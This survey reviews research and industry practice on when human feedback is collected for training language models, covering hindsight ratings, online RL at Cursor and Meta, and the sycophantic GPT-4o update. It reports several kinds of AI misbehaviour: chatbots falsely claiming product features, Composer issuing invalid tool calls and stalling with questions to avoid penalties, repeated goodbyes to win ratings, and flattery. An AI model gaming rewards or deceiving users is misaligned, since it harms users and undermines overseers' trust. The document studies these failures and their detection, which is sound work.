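People seem to judge behavior partly by where it is likely to lead, not only by what has happened so far. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares a car speeding toward a wall with one that has just escaped a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has been damaged so far, but most people would rather be in it. In the paper's experiment, 50 people made 1,812 choices between short routes of a delivery van on a grid. A model that measured how far each route fell short of the best available one typically gave people's choices a probability of 57%, compared with 54% for a model that counted only the money earned along the route and 50% for guessing. The improvement is small, and the participants had learned the rules of the game, so their forecasts were probably better than a customer's.

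### Ratings before and after a purchase

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when the model being trained can influence the forecast. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after talking to a chatbot, $s$ the facts about the products, and $U$ the benefit the customer eventually gets. A rating on the spot reflects the foresight value, and a rating after the outcome reflects the hindsight value:

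$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[U(s,z)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\,[U(s,z)]$$

In the first formula, the facts come from the customer's beliefs $b$, which the chatbot has just shaped. In the second, they come from a separate model of the world, $P_W$. The customer's state of mind still affects what they buy, but no longer affects the estimate of how well the product works.

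Liang and colleagues also prove that longer hindsight brings judgements closer to those of someone who has seen every consequence. If the judge sees $N$ steps of the outcome, the error in comparing two outputs is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step, and each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit falls from 18 with no hindsight to 0.09 after 50 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it is still about 120 after 50 steps, so advice with distant consequences needs much longer hindsight. The proof covers only the consequences that come after the cutoff and assumes that the judge has seen the earlier ones correctly.

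In the main experiment, a simulated customer with one absolute requirement asked a shop's chatbot about three products. The chatbot had information about the products' features, while the customer could see at most their prices. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, decided what to buy, and then said which of two shops had given better service. With immediate feedback, it compared the shops right after deciding what to buy. With partial hindsight, it first learned whether its purchase met the requirement. With full hindsight, it also learned about the products it hadn't bought. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each task and used them to train small Llama models, either with a reward model and PPO or directly with DPO.

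One customer needed a television that could play 3D films and wanted the cheapest that did.

| Television | Price | What the chatbot knew about 3D |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,807 | Plays 3D films |
| B | $1,475 | Plays 3D films |
| C | $953 | Not specified |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that all three options could play 3D films, and the customer chose C. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight explained that C's 3D capability wasn't specified, and the customer chose B. If a judge compares the two conversations without knowing whether C can play 3D films, C seems to offer the same thing as B for $522 less, so the judge prefers the first chatbot and training makes the false claim more likely. If the judge first learns that C can't play 3D films, the judge prefers the second chatbot and training makes the false claim less likely.

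Liang and colleagues score true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that misses the requirement. A suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If C can't play 3D films, buying C scores −1 and buying B scores 1. If it can, C scores 1 and B scores 0.65. C therefore has the higher expected score only if the chance that it plays 3D films is above 85%. The chatbot's claim made the customer certain that C plays 3D films, without changing whether it does.

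The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement, although they were almost perfectly satisfied when they bought it. Immediate feedback had the same effect on chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses. It did more damage with PPO than with DPO, probably because under PPO the policy keeps generating new answers and moves toward whatever the reward model overrates.

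In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how often a Llama-3-8B chatbot told customers that a product had the feature they wanted, before and after training on immediate feedback. When the chatbot had no information about the feature, the share of answers claiming that the product had it rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the chatbot knew that the product lacked the feature, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Its answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it had not become much more confused about the facts but had mostly stopped reporting them.

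### The same people before and after learning the outcome

Liang and colleagues then tested two DPO-trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Each person had a shopping requirement, got information from one of the models, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

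| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first rating differed little between a chatbot that harmed its customers and one that helped them. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the rating did not correlate significantly with true utility.

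The study typically took under five minutes, so the second rating came at most a few minutes after the first. The same people rated the same conversations both times, and either rating could have reached a training system equally fast. The timing of a person's judgment can therefore matter even when turnaround hardly changes.

The study was simpler than real shopping, because nobody spent their own money and the outcome was a clear yes or no. The training labels also came from the simulated customer. Liang and colleagues checked these labels by having 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the simulated customer in all ten. Ten scenarios are too few to establish close agreement, since a simulated customer that agreed with the majority only 80% of the time would match all ten in 11% of tests.

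### When the simulated outcome is wrong

Hindsight simulation is meant to give the judge information about a decision's consequences without waiting for them to occur. After the customer decides, a language model generates a plausible outcome, and the judge sees it before giving a preference. As long as the language model doesn't see the conversation, the chatbot can't improve this simulated outcome by exaggerating.

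The simulator can be fairly weak. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes for its own training with PPO, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the much larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback. A model can therefore help correct its own training signal, at least when the outcome is as simple as whether a television has a certain feature.

Wrong simulations can still do harm. If a simulator wrongly predicts that a certain diet works, a chatbot can earn good ratings by sincerely recommending it, and training will reinforce that mistaken recommendation. If the chatbot's claims get into the simulator's prompt, they could also influence the simulated outcome and bring back the reward for exaggeration.

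Partial hindsight can also miss problems, as Liang and colleagues illustrate with a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight presented the $950 one as the only suitable choice. The customer bought it and the racks did adjust, so hindsight about that purchase would reveal nothing wrong. Discovering that the customer had overpaid by $180 would require information about the other dishwashers.

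### Outcomes that people miss or don't report

Real outcomes improve feedback only if people notice them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average where users had already acted against their values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. But where users had adopted false beliefs, apparently without realizing it, the share stayed above average.

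This fits the shopping results, but the evidence is weaker. Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations rather than the same user before and after. Their classifier also identified harmful actions partly by users' expressions of regret, so this selection method partly explains the low ratings in that group.

Some effects are too gradual to see in a single conversation. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that relationship-seeking AI put people in a better mood than relationship-avoiding AI, but the improvement faded over repeated sessions and brought no lasting benefit to well-being. Ratings collected after each session would still have favored the relationship-seeking AI, especially early on.

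People who know the outcome may also be too polite to report a failure. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small shopping model that learned each night from the reactions of simulated users. Some users thanked it warmly for its effort and left without what they wanted. In three of five runs, the system mistook one to three such reactions for success on the first night, and the model's test scores, which fell to between 0 and 3, never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57, close to the 62 of models that learned from the true outcomes. Waiting longer for feedback wouldn't have helped, because the users already knew that the model had failed. The system needed to record whether the purchase had succeeded.

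### Judging unfinished work

With a long task, a person may have to judge a plan or a chain of reasoning before it is complete. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people imagine how the work will continue and compare it with what the model could have done instead. They represent this judgement as regret:

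$$\text{regret}(q,o) = V^{*}(q) - Q^{\mu}(q,o)$$

$V^{*}(q)$ is the value of continuing as well as possible from the work so far, $q$. $Q^{\mu}(q,o)$ is the value of taking step $o$ and then continuing as the policy $\mu$ would. If the best continuation is worth 10 and a weak policy would turn this step into a result worth 7, the regret is 3. If a stronger policy would reach 9 from the same step, the regret is 1. A label on half-finished work can therefore go out of date when the policy improves, even if the person's goals stay the same. The human study described earlier supports this part of the argument, because people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behavior they preferred.

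Kim and colleagues' training method, RePO, adds a term to DPO that accounts for how much the policy being trained differs, over the rest of the answer, from the policy that wrote it. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, RePO had a length-adjusted win rate of 55.1% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 32.9% for DPO. KTO, a method based on how people weigh gains and losses, reached 52.3% on AlpacaEval 2 but scored higher than RePO on another chat benchmark, Arena-Hard (63.9% compared with 60.1%).

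These results don't show that people judge unfinished work in this way. The chat experiments used synthetic preference data and AI judges. In the mathematics experiments, the preferred solution was the correct one, so nobody had to forecast anything, yet RePO still generally did better than DPO. Its advantage may come from a better training rule rather than a better description of human judgement.

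### The costs of waiting

One problem with late feedback is that outcomes depend partly on luck. If advice A succeeds 60% of the time and advice B 50%, and one person tries each, both succeed or both fail half the time. A alone succeeds 30% of the time and B alone 20%, so the worse advice looks better in two out of every five cases that show a difference. An expert who could pick the better advice in advance 80% of the time would supply much better labels.

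Knox and colleagues give the example of a lottery ticket, which can be a poor purchase even if it wins. A developer may therefore want people to judge the decision and ignore the result. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that training people to use a particular standard brought their choices close to it. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker and less consistent effects.

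Late results are also hard to connect to one decision. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, had models buy produce for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. A customer who received too little one day might reduce their orders weeks later, after dozens of other decisions. Training on quick daily scores for restocking single products raised those scores but lowered the 90-day profit, because delivery fees, ageing stock and a shared pool of cash linked one day's purchases to the next.

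Bansal and colleagues got a more useful signal by restarting the simulation from a saved morning near the end of the 90 days. They ran four continuations with the same random events and rewarded those that beat the profit of an earlier run. A real business can't replay the same month like this. Even with the replays, the final results were noisy. Over 12 test quarters, the trained model earned $1,489 more per quarter than the untrained one, with a standard error of $1,133. If that is the true difference, it would take about 28 quarters (seven years) of real trading with each model for the difference to reach two standard errors.

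Outcome labels are also scarce. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models for people's well-being, notes that developers rarely measure long-term outcomes and struggle to turn them into frequent training signals. Users who report back may also be unrepresentative, for example because they are angry. The policy will also have changed by the time an outcome is known. At one update a minute, a 90-day outcome arrives 129,600 updates after the advice. As with hurried labels, a developer could rely on immediate judgements for most outputs and follow up on a random sample to check how the advice turned out.

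### When there is nothing to wait for

For some tasks, such as choosing the better-looking of two images, the funnier joke or the friendlier greeting, the person's reaction is the outcome, so a fast label loses no information about consequences. This depends more on the purpose of the question than on the type of output. A person asked which of the same two images will sell more shoes has to predict the outcome.

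For tasks that call for a forecast, developers can separately choose when people judge and how quickly the labels reach training. Liang and colleagues varied only what the judge knew. An experiment could measure both effects by collecting ratings before and after the outcome and delivering each kind to training either immediately or a fixed number of updates later.

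## Evidence from deployed systems that learn from users within hours or seconds

Some companies train models on the behavior of real users or on answers from large crowds, and can release a new version within hours. These systems show how feedback loops behave when people are doing real work and the model keeps changing for months. But the companies rarely run a slower loop for comparison, and usually only they report the results.

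### Labeling in rounds at Meta

Meta collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions. Before training each one, the team gathered comparisons of the latest version's replies to keep the reward model accurate. The third version learned only from the second version's outputs and got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. The team then added the best outputs of all earlier versions to the training data and reports that this solved the problem, but gives no figures.

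*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each with new comparisons. The reward model learned from all comparisons collected so far, while DPO used mainly the latest batches. This fits with labels becoming outdated sooner when they train a policy directly.

*CharacterFlywheel* covers a later Meta project, the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta deployed eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. It compared user behavior on each new version and the existing one in a seven-day A/B test.

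The project also measured how well reward models predicted labels collected after their training. Some annotators judged the last reply in a saved conversation, and others chatted with a character and judged its replies as they went. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Reward model trained on labels up to | Saved conversations: newest training batch | Saved conversations: next batch | Live chats: newest training batch | Live chats: next batch |
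|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23, 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 60.8% | 50.3% |
| October 18, 2024 | 72.1% | 55.7% | 64.4% | 51.0% |
| November 18, 2024 | 72.5% | 61.9% | 62.8% | 54.6% |

On live chats, reward models did little better than guessing on labels from the next batch, which came four to six weeks later. The policy, the product and some of the questions put to annotators had all changed in the meantime, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure staleness alone. Labels are also noisy when they judge how engaging a reply is. In a separate test, training a reward model raised its accuracy by only about one point on single annotators' labels, but by four points on pairs where three annotators agreed.

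One of Meta's A/B tests isolated the effect of using more recent prompts. Two policies started from the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and trained with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. Active users engaged 10.6% more with the policy trained on recent prompts, and a measure of how often people used the characters at all was 1.6% higher. This is good evidence that recent data can help, but the test varied the age of the conversations that supplied the prompts, not the age of the human labels. More engagement also doesn't necessarily mean better conversations.

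### Cursor Tab: a new version every two hours

Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor trains the model on these decisions. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability $p$ of being accepted, its expected reward is

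$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of -0.15. The policy therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The actual reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

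The training method estimates how a small change in the policy would affect the reward. Without a correction, that estimate is valid only for suggestions from the current policy, so after each update Cursor releases the new version and collects new responses. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, or about 25 to 33 million per cycle, although many of them lead to no suggestion.

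The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions. If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79 and still accept about 30.

A much slower system might have achieved some of this. Jackson and colleagues mention that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, used a small separate model to decide when to hide a suggestion. They don't compare their loop with such a filter or with a slower version of the same training. As described, the reward also doesn't account for bugs that programmers find after accepting a suggestion.

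### Composer: a new version every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits a project at the user's request. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), its reinforcement learning takes place in environments built to resemble real Cursor sessions. In March 2026, Cursor described an additional loop that learns from real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, give these steps:

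1. Release the current version and record billions of tokens of interaction with users.
2. Convert the users' responses into rewards.
3. Update the model's weights.
4. Run the new version on a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to look for significant losses.
5. If it passes, release it and start again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Users typically respond within an hour of an edit, so their reaction time is only part of the turnaround.

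Despite this delay, Composer's data stays almost entirely on-policy, because the loop trains on a large batch from the current version and then collects new data, which implies very few updates per cycle. A team that ran the same procedure once a week would also have on-policy data, but it would complete one cycle while Composer's loop completed about 34. It could pool the week's data, which would cut the random error in its update by a factor of nearly six, but it couldn't see how users responded to each small change before making the next.

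Jackson and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the data on-policy. Rewards from real users are so noisy that progress already requires large batches, and older data would make training even harder. Older data would also increase the risk of reinforcing a behavior after it stops helping. Both reasons are consistent with the experiments on outdated samples, though some methods in those experiments worked with much older data than Cursor allows.

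Cursor used the loop to improve Composer 1.5 and reports these A/B results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits remain in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response latency | −10.3% |

These figures suggest that training on users' responses worked. They don't show that the speed of training was the cause, because no group of users had a model trained more slowly on the same feedback. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The improvements may also be connected, since users who wait less for a response may complain less.

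The first measure is closer to an outcome than a click on a suggestion, because a user who finds a fault will often remove the edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent and more informative as agents take on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours to judge a finished result. Feedback would then take longer to reach the training loop.

### Rewards that the model learned to exploit

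Composer's training went wrong twice because of how Cursor turned users' responses into rewards. The first case involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. For example, if success earns 1 and failure earns −1, trying a task with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call earns nothing. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

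In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead of writing any. Some questions were useful, but the reward gave Composer no incentive to stop asking. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

An agent can raise the share of its edits that users keep by asking questions instead of making risky edits. Suppose it makes 70 safe edits, of which users keep 90%, and 30 risky ones, of which they keep half. Users keep 78 of the 100 edits. If the agent replaces half of the risky edits with questions, users keep about 70 of 85, or 83%. The share has risen, but users have fewer working edits. A company that reports this share should therefore also report how many edits the agent makes.

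Meta found the opposite bias in its chat characters, where clarifying questions earned too little reward rather than too much. Users often saved their thumbs-up for the final answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up favored long answers over questions.

Both of Cursor's failures could have happened in a slower loop. A weekly loop that discarded broken tool calls would have created the same incentive. Slower systems have had similar problems. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million saved responses from Meta's AI assistant to predict which ones users would mark with a heart. They then trained three policies that differed only in the weight given to this prediction. Each training run took one or two days.

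| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The policy with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even when the user hadn't finished. Its helpfulness score also fell by 16%.

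Fresher feedback probably wouldn't have corrected this. The 28% increase came from real users responding to the new policy, so a loop that immediately trained on their hearts would have reinforced the change. New labels can correct a reward model that wrongly predicts what people will do, but they don't help if the model predicts clicks accurately and clicks are a poor measure of quality.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward exploitation is a bigger risk in their loop, because the policy can take advantage of faults anywhere in the system that collects and processes user responses. They also argue that such behavior is harder to hide from real users than from a simulated test, since people complain when their work doesn't get done. Complaints help only if they affect the reward or someone reads them. Users could see when a broken tool call left a task unfinished, but the reward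 did not account for those cases.

A fast loop probably makes such failures both appear and get noticed sooner. A fault that takes 20 updates to become obvious would take about four days with five-hour cycles and 20 weeks with weekly ones. The developer would learn about it months earlier, but would have much less time to react before it became severe.

These failures can also occur without user feedback. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that a later version of Composer learned to exploit rewards on synthetic coding tasks. Cursor found those cases with automated monitoring agents.

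### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

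The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including ones to memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favor agreeable answers.

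OpenAI wrote in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". "Short-term" here describes when users judged an answer, so the quote is little evidence of how soon their ratings reached training. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so it was not running a continuous loop like Cursor's.

We therefore can't conclude from this case that low latency causes sycophancy. The ratings would have rewarded the same flattery whether they reached training within an hour or after six months. The more likely problem is what the ratings rewarded. OpenAI planned to address this by giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is similar to using hindsight ratings in the shopping experiments.

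### Checking a model that changes several times a day

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. It has since said it will block releases over behavioral problems even when the A/B results look good.

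A five-hour cycle leaves experts little time to get to know each new version. The problem with GPT-4o became clear two days after the release finished. In that time, a loop at Composer's pace could have released nine or ten more versions. Each would have differed only slightly from the last, which could have made the change harder for users to notice.

Automated tests can miss gradual changes too. Suppose a test allows each version to score up to 0.5% worse than the one before. Over a week of five-hour cycles, 34 such losses would compound to about 16% without any version failing. Also comparing each version with a fixed older one would catch this, provided the test measures the right behavior.

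A/B tests are slow to detect small changes, especially when the signal is rare. Users of Meta's assistant gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages. With a million prompts in each group, Han and colleagues could only just distinguish a 9.7% increase from chance. Detecting a 1% increase would take about 80 million prompts in each group. A company that updates every few hours may therefore have to test the combined effect of many versions, because testing each one would take too long.

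A disagreement between two reward models can provide an earlier warning. Before Meta released the twelfth version of its chat characters, one reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations. The figure for internal conversations was only 43.7%. After the release, active users engaged 2.9% less. Meta concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model, and it now aims to keep the win rate below 65%. This check takes no time from users, but Meta based the limit on a few releases of one product.

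The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* describes a framework from Princeton researchers that shortens the loop even further by treating a user's next message as feedback on the previous answer. A second model rates that answer as good, bad or neutral while the agent handles the next request, and new weights take effect without interrupting the conversation. If the second model mistakes polite thanks for a sign of success, as happened with the simulated shoppers, the error could change the agent before anyone reviews it.

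A developer can protect most users by giving each new version to a small group first. Meta typically assigned 10% of its traffic to each version in a test. The training data would still come from the latest policy, but fewer people would be using it, so each batch would take longer to collect.

### Customer-support staff who label as they work

*Agent-in-the-Loop* describes a trial at Airbnb with 40 support staff and more than 5,000 customer cases. For each customer message, an AI system searched a collection of help documents and company policies and suggested two replies. The staff member then supplied four kinds of feedback:

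- which reply was better, and by how much
- whether they used it, and why
- whether the documents the system had found were relevant
- which useful documents it had missed

Airbnb's customer support agents each labeled about 11 cases a day and had hours to answer a customer, so they didn't have to rush. The company's earlier process relied on spreadsheets and separate labeling software, and took three months to update the models. The new process cut this to weeks.

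The models trained on the new labels did better on all five measures in the table, each given as a percentage or a score out of 100. "Filter" refers to a language model that removed seemingly inconsistent or unreliable labels.

| Measure | Before | Old process | New labels, no filter | New labels with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 63.4 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 70.8 |
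| Top 8 documents that were relevant | 35.7 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 41.0 |
| Overlap with documents people cited | 9.7 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 13.4 |
| Helpfulness | 65.8 | 69.1 | 69.6 | 71.3 |
| Correctness | 85.1 | 86.8 | 88.0 | 88.2 |

The last column comes from the main experiment. In the separate test of the filter, some of these figures were up to one point lower. Without the filter, the new labels did no better than the old ones on the first three measures, but they were still ahead by about one point on correctness and half a point on helpfulness. The filter may therefore explain the gains on the first three measures better than the faster process does.

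Even that lead has several possible explanations. The new labels came from people who were handling the cases and knew their details. The test cases were the most recent tenth of those labeled the new way, so they resembled the new training data more than the old. Airbnb also didn't train models on the same labels at two different speeds.

In a controlled test within the trial, staff used the same software to label about 2,000 cases, either during the conversation or after it ended. Reviewers checked whether the labels fitted what staff had told the customer. The table shows the average of human and language-model reviews.

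| Type of label | Labeled during the conversation | Labeled afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Better reply | 67% | 67% |
| Whether they used the reply | 75% | 75% |
| Relevance of documents | 95% | 95% |
| Missing documents | 76% | 64% |

Waiting measurably harmed only the labels for missing documents, perhaps because people forgot which sources they had used. The human reviewers found a gap of 6.5 points and the language model found one of 18.5, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Unusually, this test varied when real people gave their judgements while keeping the tool the same, but it measured the quality of the labels and not what a model learned from them.

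Airbnb also found that training on a mixture of old and new labels worked better than training on new labels alone. With the mixture, the share of relevant documents among the top eight was 8% higher on older cases and 4% higher on recent ones.

### Answers from app users in seconds

Rapidata's chief executive, Jason Corkill, told VentureBeat that 50% to 60% of app users choose to answer one of its questions instead of watching an advertisement. He also said that a few clients send requests for judgements directly from the machines training their models. The article relies on a company press release and an interview, and the account that follows also comes from the company.

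Rapidata's *Continuous human feedback for RLHF* proposes using human rankings in place of a reward model. A developer sends the service several outputs for the same prompt, people choose the better of two at a time, and the service combines their choices into a ranking. Using these rankings would remove the risk of a reward model going out of date, but people would have to judge every output used in training.

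The advertised speed depends heavily on how many items people are judging at once. Rapidata says that a training step takes three to eight seconds, and gives an example of 6,320 judgements a minute across 323 items. That is about 20 a minute for each item, or fewer than three in eight seconds. A group of eight outputs contains 28 possible pairs, so judging each pair once would take nearly a minute and a half. If everyone judged the same item, it could receive more than 800 judgements in eight seconds. A ranking based on many votes can therefore come back in seconds, but not for hundreds of items at once.

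A full training run might still be possible. An update on 512 outputs in groups of eight needs 64 rankings. At 50 judgements per ranking, the minimum in one of Rapidata's examples, each update needs 3,200 judgements, which would take the service about 30 seconds at full capacity. A thousand updates would need 3.2 million judgements and take a little over eight hours. With 200 judgements per ranking, the same run would take about 34 hours.

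The developer sets a time limit, 300 seconds in Rapidata's examples, so that slow responses don't hold up training. When time runs out, the service returns the responses it has received. In one illustration, a batch has 412 of its planned 600 responses after 253 seconds, and at that rate it would have about 490 at the 300-second limit. Close comparisons may be underrepresented if people take longer to judge them.

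Developers can also change the question during a run, for example from "Which image looks better?" to "Which image has higher visual quality?" This makes it easy to correct a poor instruction, but combining all the labels to train a reward model would then mix answers to two slightly different questions.

Both example questions are about images, which people can compare at a glance. The service also accepts text, video and audio, but quick votes work less well for long factual answers.

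Rapidata's lunar-lander demonstration used a slower and more conventional method. The agent controlled a simulated spacecraft, and people compared short clips of its attempts to land. A reward model began with 500 comparisons and received 19 more batches of 200, one after every 500,000 steps. The agent learned to land slowly and consistently.

The demonstration shows that, after a little practice, app users can supply labels good enough to train a simple agent. It doesn't show that speed helped, because Rapidata gives no turnaround times for the labels and reports no run with slower ones. The reward model learned in batches, so labels that took a day to arrive could have trained the same agent if the simulation had paused for them. This would have added about 20 days of waiting.

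The agent also became more cautious in the second half of training, as the reward model gave more credit for firing the main engine near the ground. Rapidata sees this as a sign that people preferred safer landings, and the question they answered did specify a slow one. But it could also mean that the policy had started to overdo a behavior that the reward model favored. Rapidata could test this by having people compare landings from the middle and the end of training. It could also check the game's built-in score, which it didn't use in training.
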